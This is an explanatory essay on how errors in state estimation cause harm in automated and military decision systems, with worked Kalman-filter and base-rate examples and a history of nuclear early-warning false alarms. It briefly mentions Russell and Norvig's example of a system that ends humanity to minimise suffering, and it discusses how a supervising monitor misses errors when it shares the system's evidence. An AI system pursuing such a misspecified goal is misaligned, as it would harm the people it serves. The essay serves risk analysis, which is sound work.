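# Errors in State Estimation as a Source of Harm in Autonomous and Military Decision Systems

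## What state estimation is and how its errors cause harm

State estimation means inferring the state, the facts that a decision depends on, from incomplete and noisy evidence. For an air defence battery, the state includes where an aircraft is, what it is and where it is heading. For a self-driving car, it includes the positions and speeds of everything nearby. For a software agent, it includes which files exist and which version of a program is running. These systems seldom have direct access to the state, so they estimate it from sensor readings, messages and records, and then act on the estimate. If the estimate is wrong, a system can do harm even if it has the right goal and follows its rules exactly.

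Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig list errors in state estimation first among three sources of AI risk in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook of the field. The forum post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* dates the edition to 2009 and places the passage in section 26.3, which discusses whether success in AI might end the human race. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) quotes the a warning that a system's "state estimation may be incorrect, causing it to do the wrong thing". Russell and Norvig give two examples, and point out that a person could make either mistake. A self-driving car misjudges the position of a car in the next lane and crashes, and a missile defence system detects an attack that is not happening and launches a counterattack that kills billions. They ask for checks and balances in the design,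 so that one wrong estimate cannot spread through the whole system.

In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov distrusted a false satellite alarm. He could as easily have passed it on, and the Stanley Center, a US policy organisation, thinks another officer may very well have done so. Automation changes which errors occur and how long people have to catch them. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says computers may reduce human misidentification but warns of new types of mistake. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* says shrinking warning times, for instance from hypersonic missiles, create pressure to automate, and that nobody can build a system this complex without errors.

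### From sensing to acting

An automated system repeats four steps. It senses (a radar picks up an echo), estimates (it uses this echo and earlier ones to calculate a position and speed), decides (it selects an action based on that estimate and a goal) and acts. The action changes the world and often affects what the sensors pick up next.

An error in the estimating step carries through the later steps even when they all work correctly. Shield AI (2019), a maker of military drones, gives the example of a robot that has to reach a point 10 east and 10 north on a grid. From 10 east and 5 north, it should drive north. From 10 east and 15 north, driving north takes it further from its destination. A robot that mistakes the second position for the first will therefore drive the wrong way, even though its goal and planning method are unchanged. Ordinary software can fail in the same way. MITRE,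 the US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists one in which a product assumes it is in state X when it is in state Y, and so performs incorrect operations.

Acting on an error can also reinforce it. If a radar locks on to an aircraft wrongly judged hostile and the aircraft swerves in response, the swerve may make it look more hostile.

### Predicting and correcting

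The textbook's chapter on *Robotics* gives the standard method, recursive Bayesian estimation. Because sensors are noisy and the environment is only partly observable, unpredictable and often changing, a well-designed estimator keeps a probability for every state the world might be in. It updates this distribution, called the belief state, with each new reading. Each round has two steps.

In the first step the estimator predicts. It takes the old belief and moves it forward in time with a motion model, a description of how the objects move and what the system's own last action did. In the second step it corrects. It compares each possible state with the new reading, and raises the probability of the states that explain the reading well. A sensor model supplies the comparison, by giving the probability of each reading in each state. In one formula:

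new belief(x′) = α · P(z | x′) · ∫ P(x′ | x, a) · old belief(x) dx

Here x is a possible earlier state, a the last action, x′ a possible present state and z the new reading. The integral gives the prediction, multiplying by P(z | x′) corrects it using the new reading, and α scales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. For a football-playing robot, x′ might be the position of the ball relative to the robot, and z the latest camera image.

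The new belief becomes the old belief in the next round, so the system need not store its past readings. This saves a great deal of memory and computing, but the system then treats a mistake from one round as knowledge in the next. Engineers can also get either of the system's two models wrong. The sensor model has to describe uncertainty from sensing, and the motion model has to describe uncertainty about the effects of actions. The textbook section *Uncertainty*, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, divides an agent's uncertainty into these two kinds.

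### A worked example

The Kalman filter is the version of this method for linear models and bell-shaped uncertainty. It reduces the belief to a best estimate and a variance, which is the expected squared error of that estimate. The square root of the variance gives the typical size of the error.

Suppose the filter predicts that an object is 1,000 m away, with a variance of 100 (a typical error of 10 m). A radar then measures 1,030 m, with a variance of 300 (about 17 m). The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement, and the fraction it moves is the gain:

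gain = 100 / (100 + 300) = 0.25

new estimate = 1,000 + 0.25 × (1,030 − 1,000) = 1,007.5 m

new variance = (1 − 0.25) × 100 = 75

The prediction was more reliable than the measurement, so the estimate stays closer to it. The variance falls because even a poor measurement adds some information.

Now suppose the designers wrongly set the variance of the filter's prediction to 1. The gain drops to 1/301, or about 0.003, so the measurement has almost no effect on the estimate. The new estimate is 1,000.1 m, with a reported variance of about 1. The table compares this filter with one that has a much noisier sensor whose noise the designers have described correctly.

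| Case | Gain | New estimate | Variance reported | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction variance 100, sensor variance 300 | 0.25 | 1,007.5 m | 75 | 75 |
| Same prediction, sensor variance 900, correctly described | 0.10 | 1,003.0 m | 90 | 90 |
| Prediction variance wrongly set to 1, sensor variance 300 | 0.003 | 1,000.1 m | 1 | 99 |

Tripling the sensor's noise reduces accuracy less than the false confidence does (90 against 99). The larger difference is in what the estimator passes to the next step of the loop. Suppose a protected zone begins at 1,010 m. The correct figures give about a 39% chance that the object is inside it, but the overconfident figures give a chance of less than one in a billion billion, which any sensible decision rule would ignore.

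More data corrects the error only slowly. If the object is standing still at 1,030 m and the readings average out to that, the correct filter moves its estimate halfway there after three readings, while the overconfident filter needs 300. At one reading per second, that is three seconds versus five minutes, and five minutes may be longer than the whole engagement.

Practitioners in other fields know the effect well. According to teaching slides from UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research, a filter that underestimates the covariance (the counterpart of variance when there are several quantities) makes too little use of the observation. The slides also describe a hazard that arises only when there is more than one quantity. If the filter overestimates how closely two quantities move together, a measurement of one pushes its estimate of the other too far, and with too much confidence.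 Even a small error in the model can cause problems. In a simulation described in the course notes *What can cause a Kalman filter to fail?*, the filter's model matrices were all 1% smaller than the true ones, which made the estimates worse and the confidence bounds unreliable.

Trusting the sensor too much is also a fault. If the radar's variance were set to 3 instead of 300, the gain in the example would be 0.97 and the estimate would jump to 1,029 m. Any stray echo would cause a similar jump.

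### Tracks, fusion and identification

The example assumed that the measurement came from the object being tracked. When many objects are in view, the system keeps a track for each one, a running record of its position, motion and identity. It must first work out which measurement belongs to which track, a task called data association. If two aircraft cross and the system swaps their echoes, both tracks may still look smooth and precise, but each now carries the other aircraft's identity. The Kalman gain does not prevent this error, because it depends only on the variances and not on which aircraft produced the echo.

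Sensor fusion combines several sources of evidence into one estimate. In missile warning, as RAND describes it, satellites look for the hot gases of a launch, radars look for missiles in flight, and operators want to see the event on both, which screens out alarms that come from only one kind of sensor. The benefit depends on the sources' errors being independent. If two sensors each have a variance of 300, averaging them reduces the variance to 150 when their errors are unrelated. If both have the same error, the variance stays at 300, but a filter that assumes independence still calculates it as 150. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or condition makes several supposedly independent sources wrong together.

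Fusion also affects the people who are supposed to check the machine. *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (Breaking Defense, 2018), which draws on an interview with former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, points out that pilots and ship's captains mostly see a picture that computers have assembled, rather than the enemy aircraft and ships themselves. Someone who gets all their evidence from the machine is not really an independent check on it.

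An aircraft's position and speed do not reveal whose it is, so armed forces use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers a coded query. A valid answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, or the aircraft may be civilian and carry no military equipment.

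### Kinds of error

Sun, Hadjicostis and Li (2024), in *Global and Local Error-Tolerant Decentralized State Estimation under Partially Ordered Observations*, sort errors in a stream of observations into deletions, insertions and replacements, whether a malfunction or an attacker causes them. A missed detection (failing to report a threat or object that is there) is a deletion, and a false alarm (reporting one that is not there) is an insertion. This scheme suits systems that receive discrete signals. Where a system also has to estimate distances, times and identities, a longer list is more useful:

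- Noise: random scatter around the true value. The university slides *Kalman Filtering* trace it to manufacturing imperfections, an uncertain environment and signal processing.
- Bias: an offset that stays the same or drifts slowly, as with a misaligned radar.
- Wrong association: a genuine measurement that the system attaches to the wrong object's track.
- Wrong class: an object in the right place under the wrong label, such as an airliner labelled as a fighter.
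- Stale data: a record that was true when someone made it and no longer is.
- Invented data: a detection or a statement with nothing behind it, such as a missile that is really a reflection, or a fact that a language model made up.
- Deception: false evidence that an adversary supplies on purpose, such as counterfeit satellite navigation signals.

The variance in the worked example accounts only for noise. The other six sources of error can make the estimate wrong without raising the variance. If a radar's readings have a variance of 300 m² and a bias of 20 m, averaging 100 of them brings the calculated typical error below 2 m, but the answer is still about 20 m off. Deception is even harder to guard against, because an attacker can choose the most harmful error that will pass the system's checks.

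### Wrong beliefs, wrong goals and bad decision rules

Russell and Norvig's second source of risk is a badly specified utility function, the formula that scores how good an outcome is. Their example is a system told to minimise human suffering. Since people always find some way to suffer, its best move is to end the human race. Such a system can have a flawless picture of the world. (Their third source, a learning process that leads to unintended behaviour, is the one they consider most serious.)

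A missile defence system with a wrong belief launches because its estimate shows an attack that does not exist. A system with a wrong goal launches even when its estimate correctly shows an empty sky, because its objective rewards launches. The fault can also lie in the decision rule that combines the estimate with the goal. The estimate may correctly give a 5% chance of attack, and the goal may correctly weigh the lives at stake, but the rule sets the threshold for firing far too low. A rule that acts on the best estimate and ignores the variance is similarly flawed.

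Investigators can often distinguish an estimation error from a wrong goal or a bad decision rule by rerunning the case with the true state as input. If the system then behaves well, the estimate was at fault, and the remedy is independent evidence, variances that match the actual error, and fresher data. If it still does harm, better sensors would not have helped, and they might make a system with a wrong goal more harmful by helping it pursue that goal more effectively. A wrong goal needs a new specification, and a bad rule needs different thresholds.

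A control program that has been verified as safe can still fail because of uncertainty in the state estimate. In *Safety Verification of Fault Tolerant Goal-based Control Programs with Estimation Uncertainty*, Braman and Murray calculated the probability of such failures for autonomous robots whose control programs can be verified by software.

The difference between a wrong goal and a wrong belief also matters for monitoring. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) proposed a supervising process that monitors a system's behavior, checks that it fits the designers' core intentions, and intervenes or raises an alert if it does not. This could work well against a wrong goal, but to catch a wrong belief the supervisor needs separate evidence. If it relies on the same track as the system it supervises, launching an interceptor at a phantom missile will appear to match the designers' intentions.

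In practice, a system's beliefs and its decision rule can be hard to separate. When engineers tune a detector to give few false alarms, it discards weak evidence before that evidence reaches any decision rule. The estimate then includes the engineers' judgement about which mistake is worse, and auditors who examine only the rule will miss it.

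## When an uncertain warning justifies action

A system that waited for certainty would never act, so its designers have to decide how probable a threat must be before the system responds. Decision theory gives a rule that depends only on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C_false the cost of acting when there is no threat, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when there is one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss, which rearranges to:

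p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a real threat and raising a false alarm are equally bad, a warning justifies action when the probability that the threat is real exceeds 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold drops to 1%.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule for software that sorts cases into classes, and noted that it can be right to act as if something is true when it is probably false. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it is fraudulent and costs the bank $20 if it is legitimate. Approving it loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment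 when it exceeds about 4%.

The relative losses from the two errors can also raise the threshold above 50%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to software that either keeps a donor kidney in the normal allocation sequence or routes it elsewhere. Wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence counts as a loss of 1 and wrongly diverting it as a loss of 0.5, so the software keeps it in sequence only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

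Doctors use the same formula to decide when to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines the benefit in the formula as the difference between how a sick patient fares with treatment and without it. C_miss therefore covers only the harm that acting would have prevented. In the paper's version, a treatment that prevents half as much harm needs twice the probability of disease to justify it.

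### What an alarm means when threats are rare

Calculating p for the rule requires the base rate as well as the sensor's accuracy. The base rate is how common the reported condition is, and it usually sets the prior, which is the probability the system assigns to that condition before any evidence comes in.

A hypothetical warning sensor checks for an attack every ten minutes, and the prior probability of an attack is one in a million per check. The sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks when there is no attack. In 100 million checks, there will be about 100 attacks, of which the sensor will detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of alarms (99 of 10,099) will therefore be real.

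These rates amount to about five false alarms a year and one real attack every 19 years. Under the threshold rule, a single alarm from this sensor justifies action only if missing a real attack is at least a hundred times as bad as acting on a false alarm.

Mistaking the 99% detection rate for 99% certainty is the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned of it in 2000 in the context of computer intrusion detection. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the warning had been largely ignored and that most machine-learning detectors still had a false-alarm rate of around one in a hundred. Air defence has the same problem wherever friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, as they did over Iraq in 2003.

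A classifier can also pick up the wrong base rate from its training data. Developers often train on equal numbers of threats and non-threats, because real threats are scarce. Elkan proved a formula for converting such a classifier's output to a different base rate, assuming that threats and non-threats each look the same in use as in training. If such a classifier gives a 99% probability of a threat, and the real base rate is one in a million, the corrected probability is about one in 10,000.

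### Trading false alarms against missed detections

Engineers can choose the false alarm rate, within limits. Most detectors turn the evidence into a score, such as how closely an echo matches that of a missile, and raise an alarm when the score passes a cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more real threats but also produces more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with the false alarm rate along the bottom, the detection rate up the side and one point for each cutoff. A detector no better than chance gives a diagonal line, while a good one gives a curve that rises steeply towards the top left corner.

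The table shows four points on the curve for the sensor above, assuming its scores follow bell curves of equal width with and without an attack.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 47% |

Even when the sensor misses one attack in ten, an alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true. Moving the cutoff only trades missed attacks against false alarms, and reducing one without increasing the other requires better evidence.

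The best point on the curve depends on the costs and the base rate. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) shows that at the best cutoff, the likelihood ratio equals (C_false × probability of no threat) / (C_miss × probability of a threat). The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a score is when the threat is real than when it is not. Common rules of thumb, such as picking the point nearest the top left corner, ignore the costs and the base rate. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) gives an example in which a voltage reading is used to decide on repairs. Using a cutoff that earlier researchers had recommended, instead of the best one, raised the expected cost from €1.4 million to €1.9 million.

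### Confirmation by a second sensor

Suppose a second sensor of the same quality watches the same sky, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. It confirms 98 of the 99 true alarms in the example and one of the 10,000 false ones. When both sensors raise an alarm, it is therefore true about 99% of the time.

Now suppose that a tenth of false alarms come from something that affects both sensors together, such as a fault in a shared computer. The second sensor then confirms about 1,000 of the 10,000 false alarms, and a double alarm is true only about 9% of the time. A much smaller overlap also does a lot of damage:

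| Share of false alarms that strike both sensors | Chance that a double alarm is true |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 9% |

Adding a third sensor exposed to the same fault would leave the last figure at about 9%, because whatever caused false readings in the first two would also cause one in the third. Adding a different kind of sensor, whose errors are independent of theirs, would raise it above 99%.

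Operators can check their records for shared false alarms. The two sensors in the example would raise a false alarm together about once in 1,900 years if they were independent, but about every two years with a 10% overlap. Even one shared false alarm in a decade is therefore strong evidence against independence.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) treats dependent sources as one source with several possible levels of credibility. When a new report casts doubt on a source, the method also reduces the weight of that source's earlier reports. This makes the calculation much harder, and it works only if the analyst knows where each report came from.

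### The value of looking again

A system can often put off the decision and make another observation. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, gave doctors two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat at once above the higher one, and run another test in between. The test is worth running only if one of its possible results would change what the doctor does. In the warning example, a second look with an independent sensor would either raise the probability of attack from 1% to 99% or cut it to about one in 10,000. If the threshold for acting is 50%, the second look is well worth a short delay.

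A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that cannot see the state directly. The agent keeps a belief state, as in the recursive estimation described earlier, and chooses actions for their long-run expected reward. It chooses whether to look in the same way as it chooses any other action, even when looking only improves the belief and does not change the world.

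Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) illustrate this with an agent facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The agent gains 10 points for opening the prize door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening gives the correct side 85% of the time. If the agent has only one move left, it should open a door only when it is at least 90% sure. If it has plenty of time, it should keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, which makes it about 97% sure. When listening is only 65% reliable, the required margin rises from two to five. The agent then listens about fifteen times on average instead of under three, so the less reliable sensor makes its decision slower as well as less accurate.

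Frazier and Yu proved in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* that an agent should require less and less evidence before acting as a deadline approaches, until waiting has no value and it should act on whatever it currently believes. The result holds even if the agent does not know exactly when the deadline will fall.

The deadline also comes before the threat arrives. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, a warning fails if it leaves less time than the planned response needs. Their worked example covers the ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and shows that waiting can be informative even when no message arrives. US analysts picked up no radio signals from the Japanese carriers after 26 November. They expected a fleet near Japan's island bases to transmit often and one approaching Hawaii to keep radio silence, so each further day of silence should have made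 an attack on Hawaii seem more likely.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled how often a false alarm is still unresolved when the time to decide runs out. If staff take y minutes on average to recognise a false alarm, and leaders have w minutes to decide, that chance is e^(−w/y). Their *Appendix and Supplement* puts y at about 3.5 minutes. It estimates that US leaders acting on one type of sensor would have about 20 minutes to decide if the warning was of a land-based missile, and about 3 minutes if it was of a submarine-launched one. About 0.3% of false alarms would remain unresolved after 20 minutes, and about 40% after 3 minutes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that faster military AI would shorten decision times further, although it grants that delegating decisions to AI could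 make them more rational.

Frazier and Yu's proof requires the penalty for missing the deadline to be at least half the penalty for deciding wrongly. If it is smaller, letting the deadline pass may be the best choice. Thomas Schelling's case for nuclear forces that can survive an attack rests on similar reasoning. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he wanted forces that need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first ambiguous warning. A country that can still retaliate after being hit loses much less by waiting.

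### Priors for events that have never happened

No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so the frequency of past attacks can't be used to estimate how likely one is. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds*, considers classical statistics badly unsuited to such scarce data and uses Bayesian reasoning instead, which still requires a starting assumption. To estimate how likely leaders are to launch in response to a serious false alarm, Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the number of past cases in which nobody launched. After n such cases, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). They had one case from calm periods, a Russian alert set off by a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, which gives one-third, and none from crises, which gives one-half. These figures depend more on the starting assumption than on evidence,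 and they acknowledge that some are probably too high. Their final estimate of the yearly chance of a launch on a false alarm has a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%.

A wrong prior matters less when the evidence that follows is strong. If the true prior in the warning example were one in ten million instead of one in a million, a double alarm from independent sensors would still be true about 91% of the time. With the 10% overlap, the same change in the prior would lower the figure from 9% to 1%.

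The threshold rule uses only the average of the possible priors, so a pessimistic prior can dominate the result even if it is unlikely to be right. If a planner is 90% sure that the prior is one in ten million and gives a 10% chance to one in 100,000, the average is about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely value. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck's *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* asks whether uncertainty about the probabilities should count separately when the stakes are this high. At the least, that uncertainty is a reason to value another observation more.

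Modelling even a well-documented case takes a great deal of judgement. The Pearl Harbor model would have needed about 776 estimates of how the Japanese fleet might move, so Blum and Paté-Cornell used a formula based on distance to the target to produce most of them.

### How a crisis shifts the prior

An attack is more likely during a crisis, so a good estimator should raise its prior. If the prior in the example rises a hundredfold, to one in 10,000 per check, the probability that a single alarm reflects a real attack rises from 1% to about 50%. For a double alarm with the 10% overlap, it rises from 9% to about 91%. The sensors are no more accurate than before, and a false alarm looks the same on the screen.

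It is hard to know how much political tension should raise the estimated chance of attack. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair as writing that NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, in effect gave strategic intelligence the same weight as its satellites or its radars. Positive signs from any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment, so political tension and one false alarm could have been enough. In the example, an alarm multiplies the odds of attack by 9,900. If tension alone raised the odds by as much, the chance of attack would be about 1% in every ten minutes, and an attack would have been almost certain during the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis, when none occurred.

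In a crisis, NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it. This can be reasonable, but it means that an ordinary breakdown could count as evidence of war. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) estimated that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning (firing before any warhead has landed), a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

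Tension can also affect the decision twice, by raising the prior probability of an attack and by leading operators who expect one to read an ambiguous echo as hostile. A false alarm may itself add to the tension. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, describe how a false alarm can leave one state feeling threatened while the other does not know that anything is wrong. The threatened state then judges the next alarm using a higher prior than it has good reason to hold.

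### Costs that are hard to compare

The rule also requires both costs to be in the same units and measured from the same baseline. Elkan shows how easily analysts get the baseline wrong. If a planner counts 1,000 deaths as the cost of a missed attack and also credits a successful interception with saving 1,000 lives, the planner counts the same people twice, which cuts a low threshold nearly in half.

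Finding common units for the harms is harder. An air defence crew may have to weigh its own lives against those of an airliner's passengers, and no measurement can determine how much each should count. Djulbegovic and colleagues include this judgement in the formula as an explicit number for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. Weapon designers could do the same. Any threshold t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, so setting a system to fire at 5% treats one miss as equal to 19 mistaken attacks. People who cannot agree on the value of a life might still be able to judge whether 19 is far too high.

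### When a miss would be fatal

If a miss would destroy the country and a false alarm would only waste some fuel, even a very small probability of attack justifies action. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is about 0.01%, and a single alarm with a 1% chance of being real is well above it. This reasoning is right for reversible steps that do little harm, such as sending people to shelters or getting aircraft off the ground.

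The case for acting on an uncertain warning fails when the action would be a catastrophe. A nuclear counterattack on a false alarm kills millions and would probably bring a real attack in return, so C_false, the loss from acting on a false alarm, is about as large as the loss the country fears. C_miss, the added loss from not acting on a real attack, may be much smaller than it seems, because launching does not stop the incoming warheads. It saves only the weapons that would otherwise be destroyed, and whatever those weapons could still achieve. If a mistaken launch causes 100 units of loss and waiting through a real attack adds only 5, launching is justified only when the probability of a real attack is above about 95%. In the illustrative example, a double alarm from fully independent sensors would meet that threshold, but one with even a 0.1% overlap would not.

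Defenders of quick launch can answer that readiness to fire deters attacks. The threshold rule cannot settle this because deterrence would affect the base rate of attacks, which the rule takes as given. Baum and colleagues accept that high alert may make a deliberate attack less likely and an accidental launch more likely, and they say the best alert level depends on the relative size of those two probabilities. They did not try to estimate either one because they expected the answer to be largely guesswork and probably quite wrong.

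## False alarms in nuclear early warning

A country that plans to launch on warning has to act on an estimate, because its missiles must leave before any enemy warhead lands. Countries plan this way because a first strike could destroy both the missiles in their silos and the command posts that would order retaliation. Between 1960 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian warning systems produced five well-known false alarms. Nobody launched a missile in response, but during some of the alarms, bomber crews sat in their aircraft with the engines running.

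### The time available

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and a submarine-launched one can take far less. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified US documents, radars gave about 15 minutes of warning in the early 1960s, and the infrared satellites that followed gave 25 to 30. The satellites can detect a launch almost at once, while most radars can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Officials must assess the warning, brief leaders and send orders within this time. Robert Gates, a White House official who later ran the CIA, wrote that the US president had three to seven minutes to decide.

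In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described confirmation by both satellites and radars, which rely on different physical effects, as a fundamental part of the design. But waiting for the second sensor leaves leaders less time to decide. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russian leaders warned of a land-based missile would most likely have 16 minutes to decide if they acted on one kind of sensor, and 11 if they waited for both. For a submarine-launched missile, waiting for both would leave them practically no time. Barrett and colleagues also assumed that the United States and Russia would insist on two kinds of sensor in calm periods but accept one in a crisis, which would remove the check when leaders are most ready to believe an alarm.

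US staff dealt with ambiguous warnings in up to three stages. Duty officers first held a missile display conference to decide whether the data showed a threat. If NORAD's commander thought there might be one, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers, who could order forces to prepare to survive an attack. A third-stage missile attack conference would have brought in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences, 147 more about possible threats to North America, and four threat assessment conferences. No missile attack conference had ever taken place.

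### The moon, a simulation and a faulty chip

On 5 October 1960, a US radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the system reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon is about 384,000 km away, so a radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back. If the radar has sent more pulses in the meantime, it can match the echo to a later pulse and calculate a much shorter distance. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) points out that an attack was implausible because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that day. Staff soon recognised the report as false. Neither Sweeney nor the National Security Archive describes any change to the radar afterwards.

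The next alarm came from software that simulated an attack, not from a sensor. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, and the same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles. Many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, attribute the alarm to a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive, however, staff were using the software to test NORAD's computers when its output somehow passed into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

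NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Radar sites detected no missiles, and after six minutes the satellites had not confirmed any either. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that, almost from the start, they had thought the warning was very probably false.

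The most famous detail of the incident is doubtful. Gates wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, heard by phone in the middle of the night that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and was a minute from calling President Carter when another call cancelled the warning. Notes by William Odom, the aide who supposedly made the calls, became public in 2020 and raise doubts about this account. Brzezinski may have combined his memories of two false alarms.

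NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. After the alarm, it built a test facility away from its headquarters, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US government's auditor. Simulated data caused more trouble before the problem was solved. *False Events*, a declassified Joint Chiefs of Staff memorandum, reports that in March 1980, during tests at a radar site not yet in service, the system treated a simulated target as real and NORAD called a missile display conference.

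The false alarm of 3 June 1980 began in the messages NORAD constantly sent to test its lines to the other command posts. These messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared, but it later showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

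Hart and Goldwater found that staff recognised the alarm as false within minutes. No sensor had detected anything, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and command posts were seeing different numbers. SAC could check the sensors because the satellites and one type of radar sent it data directly as well as through NORAD. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This automatically triggered further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming.

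The NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, from the National Security Archive, lists a smaller version of the same fault on 28 May. The fault returned on 6 June, when NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then removed the missile counts from its test messages and installed a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending out. SAC's duty officers were told that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The diagnosis was never quite complete, because NORAD reportedly could not get the suspect chip to fail again.

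Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. In 1985, GAO testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and put the cost of fixing the chip and the testing problems at over $16 million. Both judgements can be right, because the staff never came near to ordering a launch, but their precautions could have alarmed the Soviet Union. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with one of their own, a US defence official would not rule it out. Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite error, in which staff busy tracing stray data might have failed to recognise a real attack that came straight after it.

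### Reflected sunlight over Montana

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came from a satellite design meant to prevent false alarms. The Oko ("eye") satellites carried infrared sensors that could detect a missile's exhaust against black space but not against the Earth, so they watched the American missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth as seen from the satellite. This angle also reduced the amount of light reflected from the ground that reached the sensors, because the light had to cross a long stretch of atmosphere, which absorbed much of it. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, calculated that each satellite had a suitable view for about six hours a day.

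*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what probably went wrong. When the alarm sounded, shortly after midnight in Moscow, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 km up, and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay directly between it and the sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches a satellite. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite like mirrors. If the clouds were also very high, the reflected light missed most of the air that would otherwise have absorbed it. The grazing view then greatly increased the unwanted sunlight instead of suppressing it.

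The high clouds are an inference from the geometry, but Podvig also reports that the alarm was later attributed to software that could not handle reflected sunlight. As different clouds reflected the sun, the system reported one launch and then four more. Repeated reports would normally make an attack seem more likely, but all five had the same cause.

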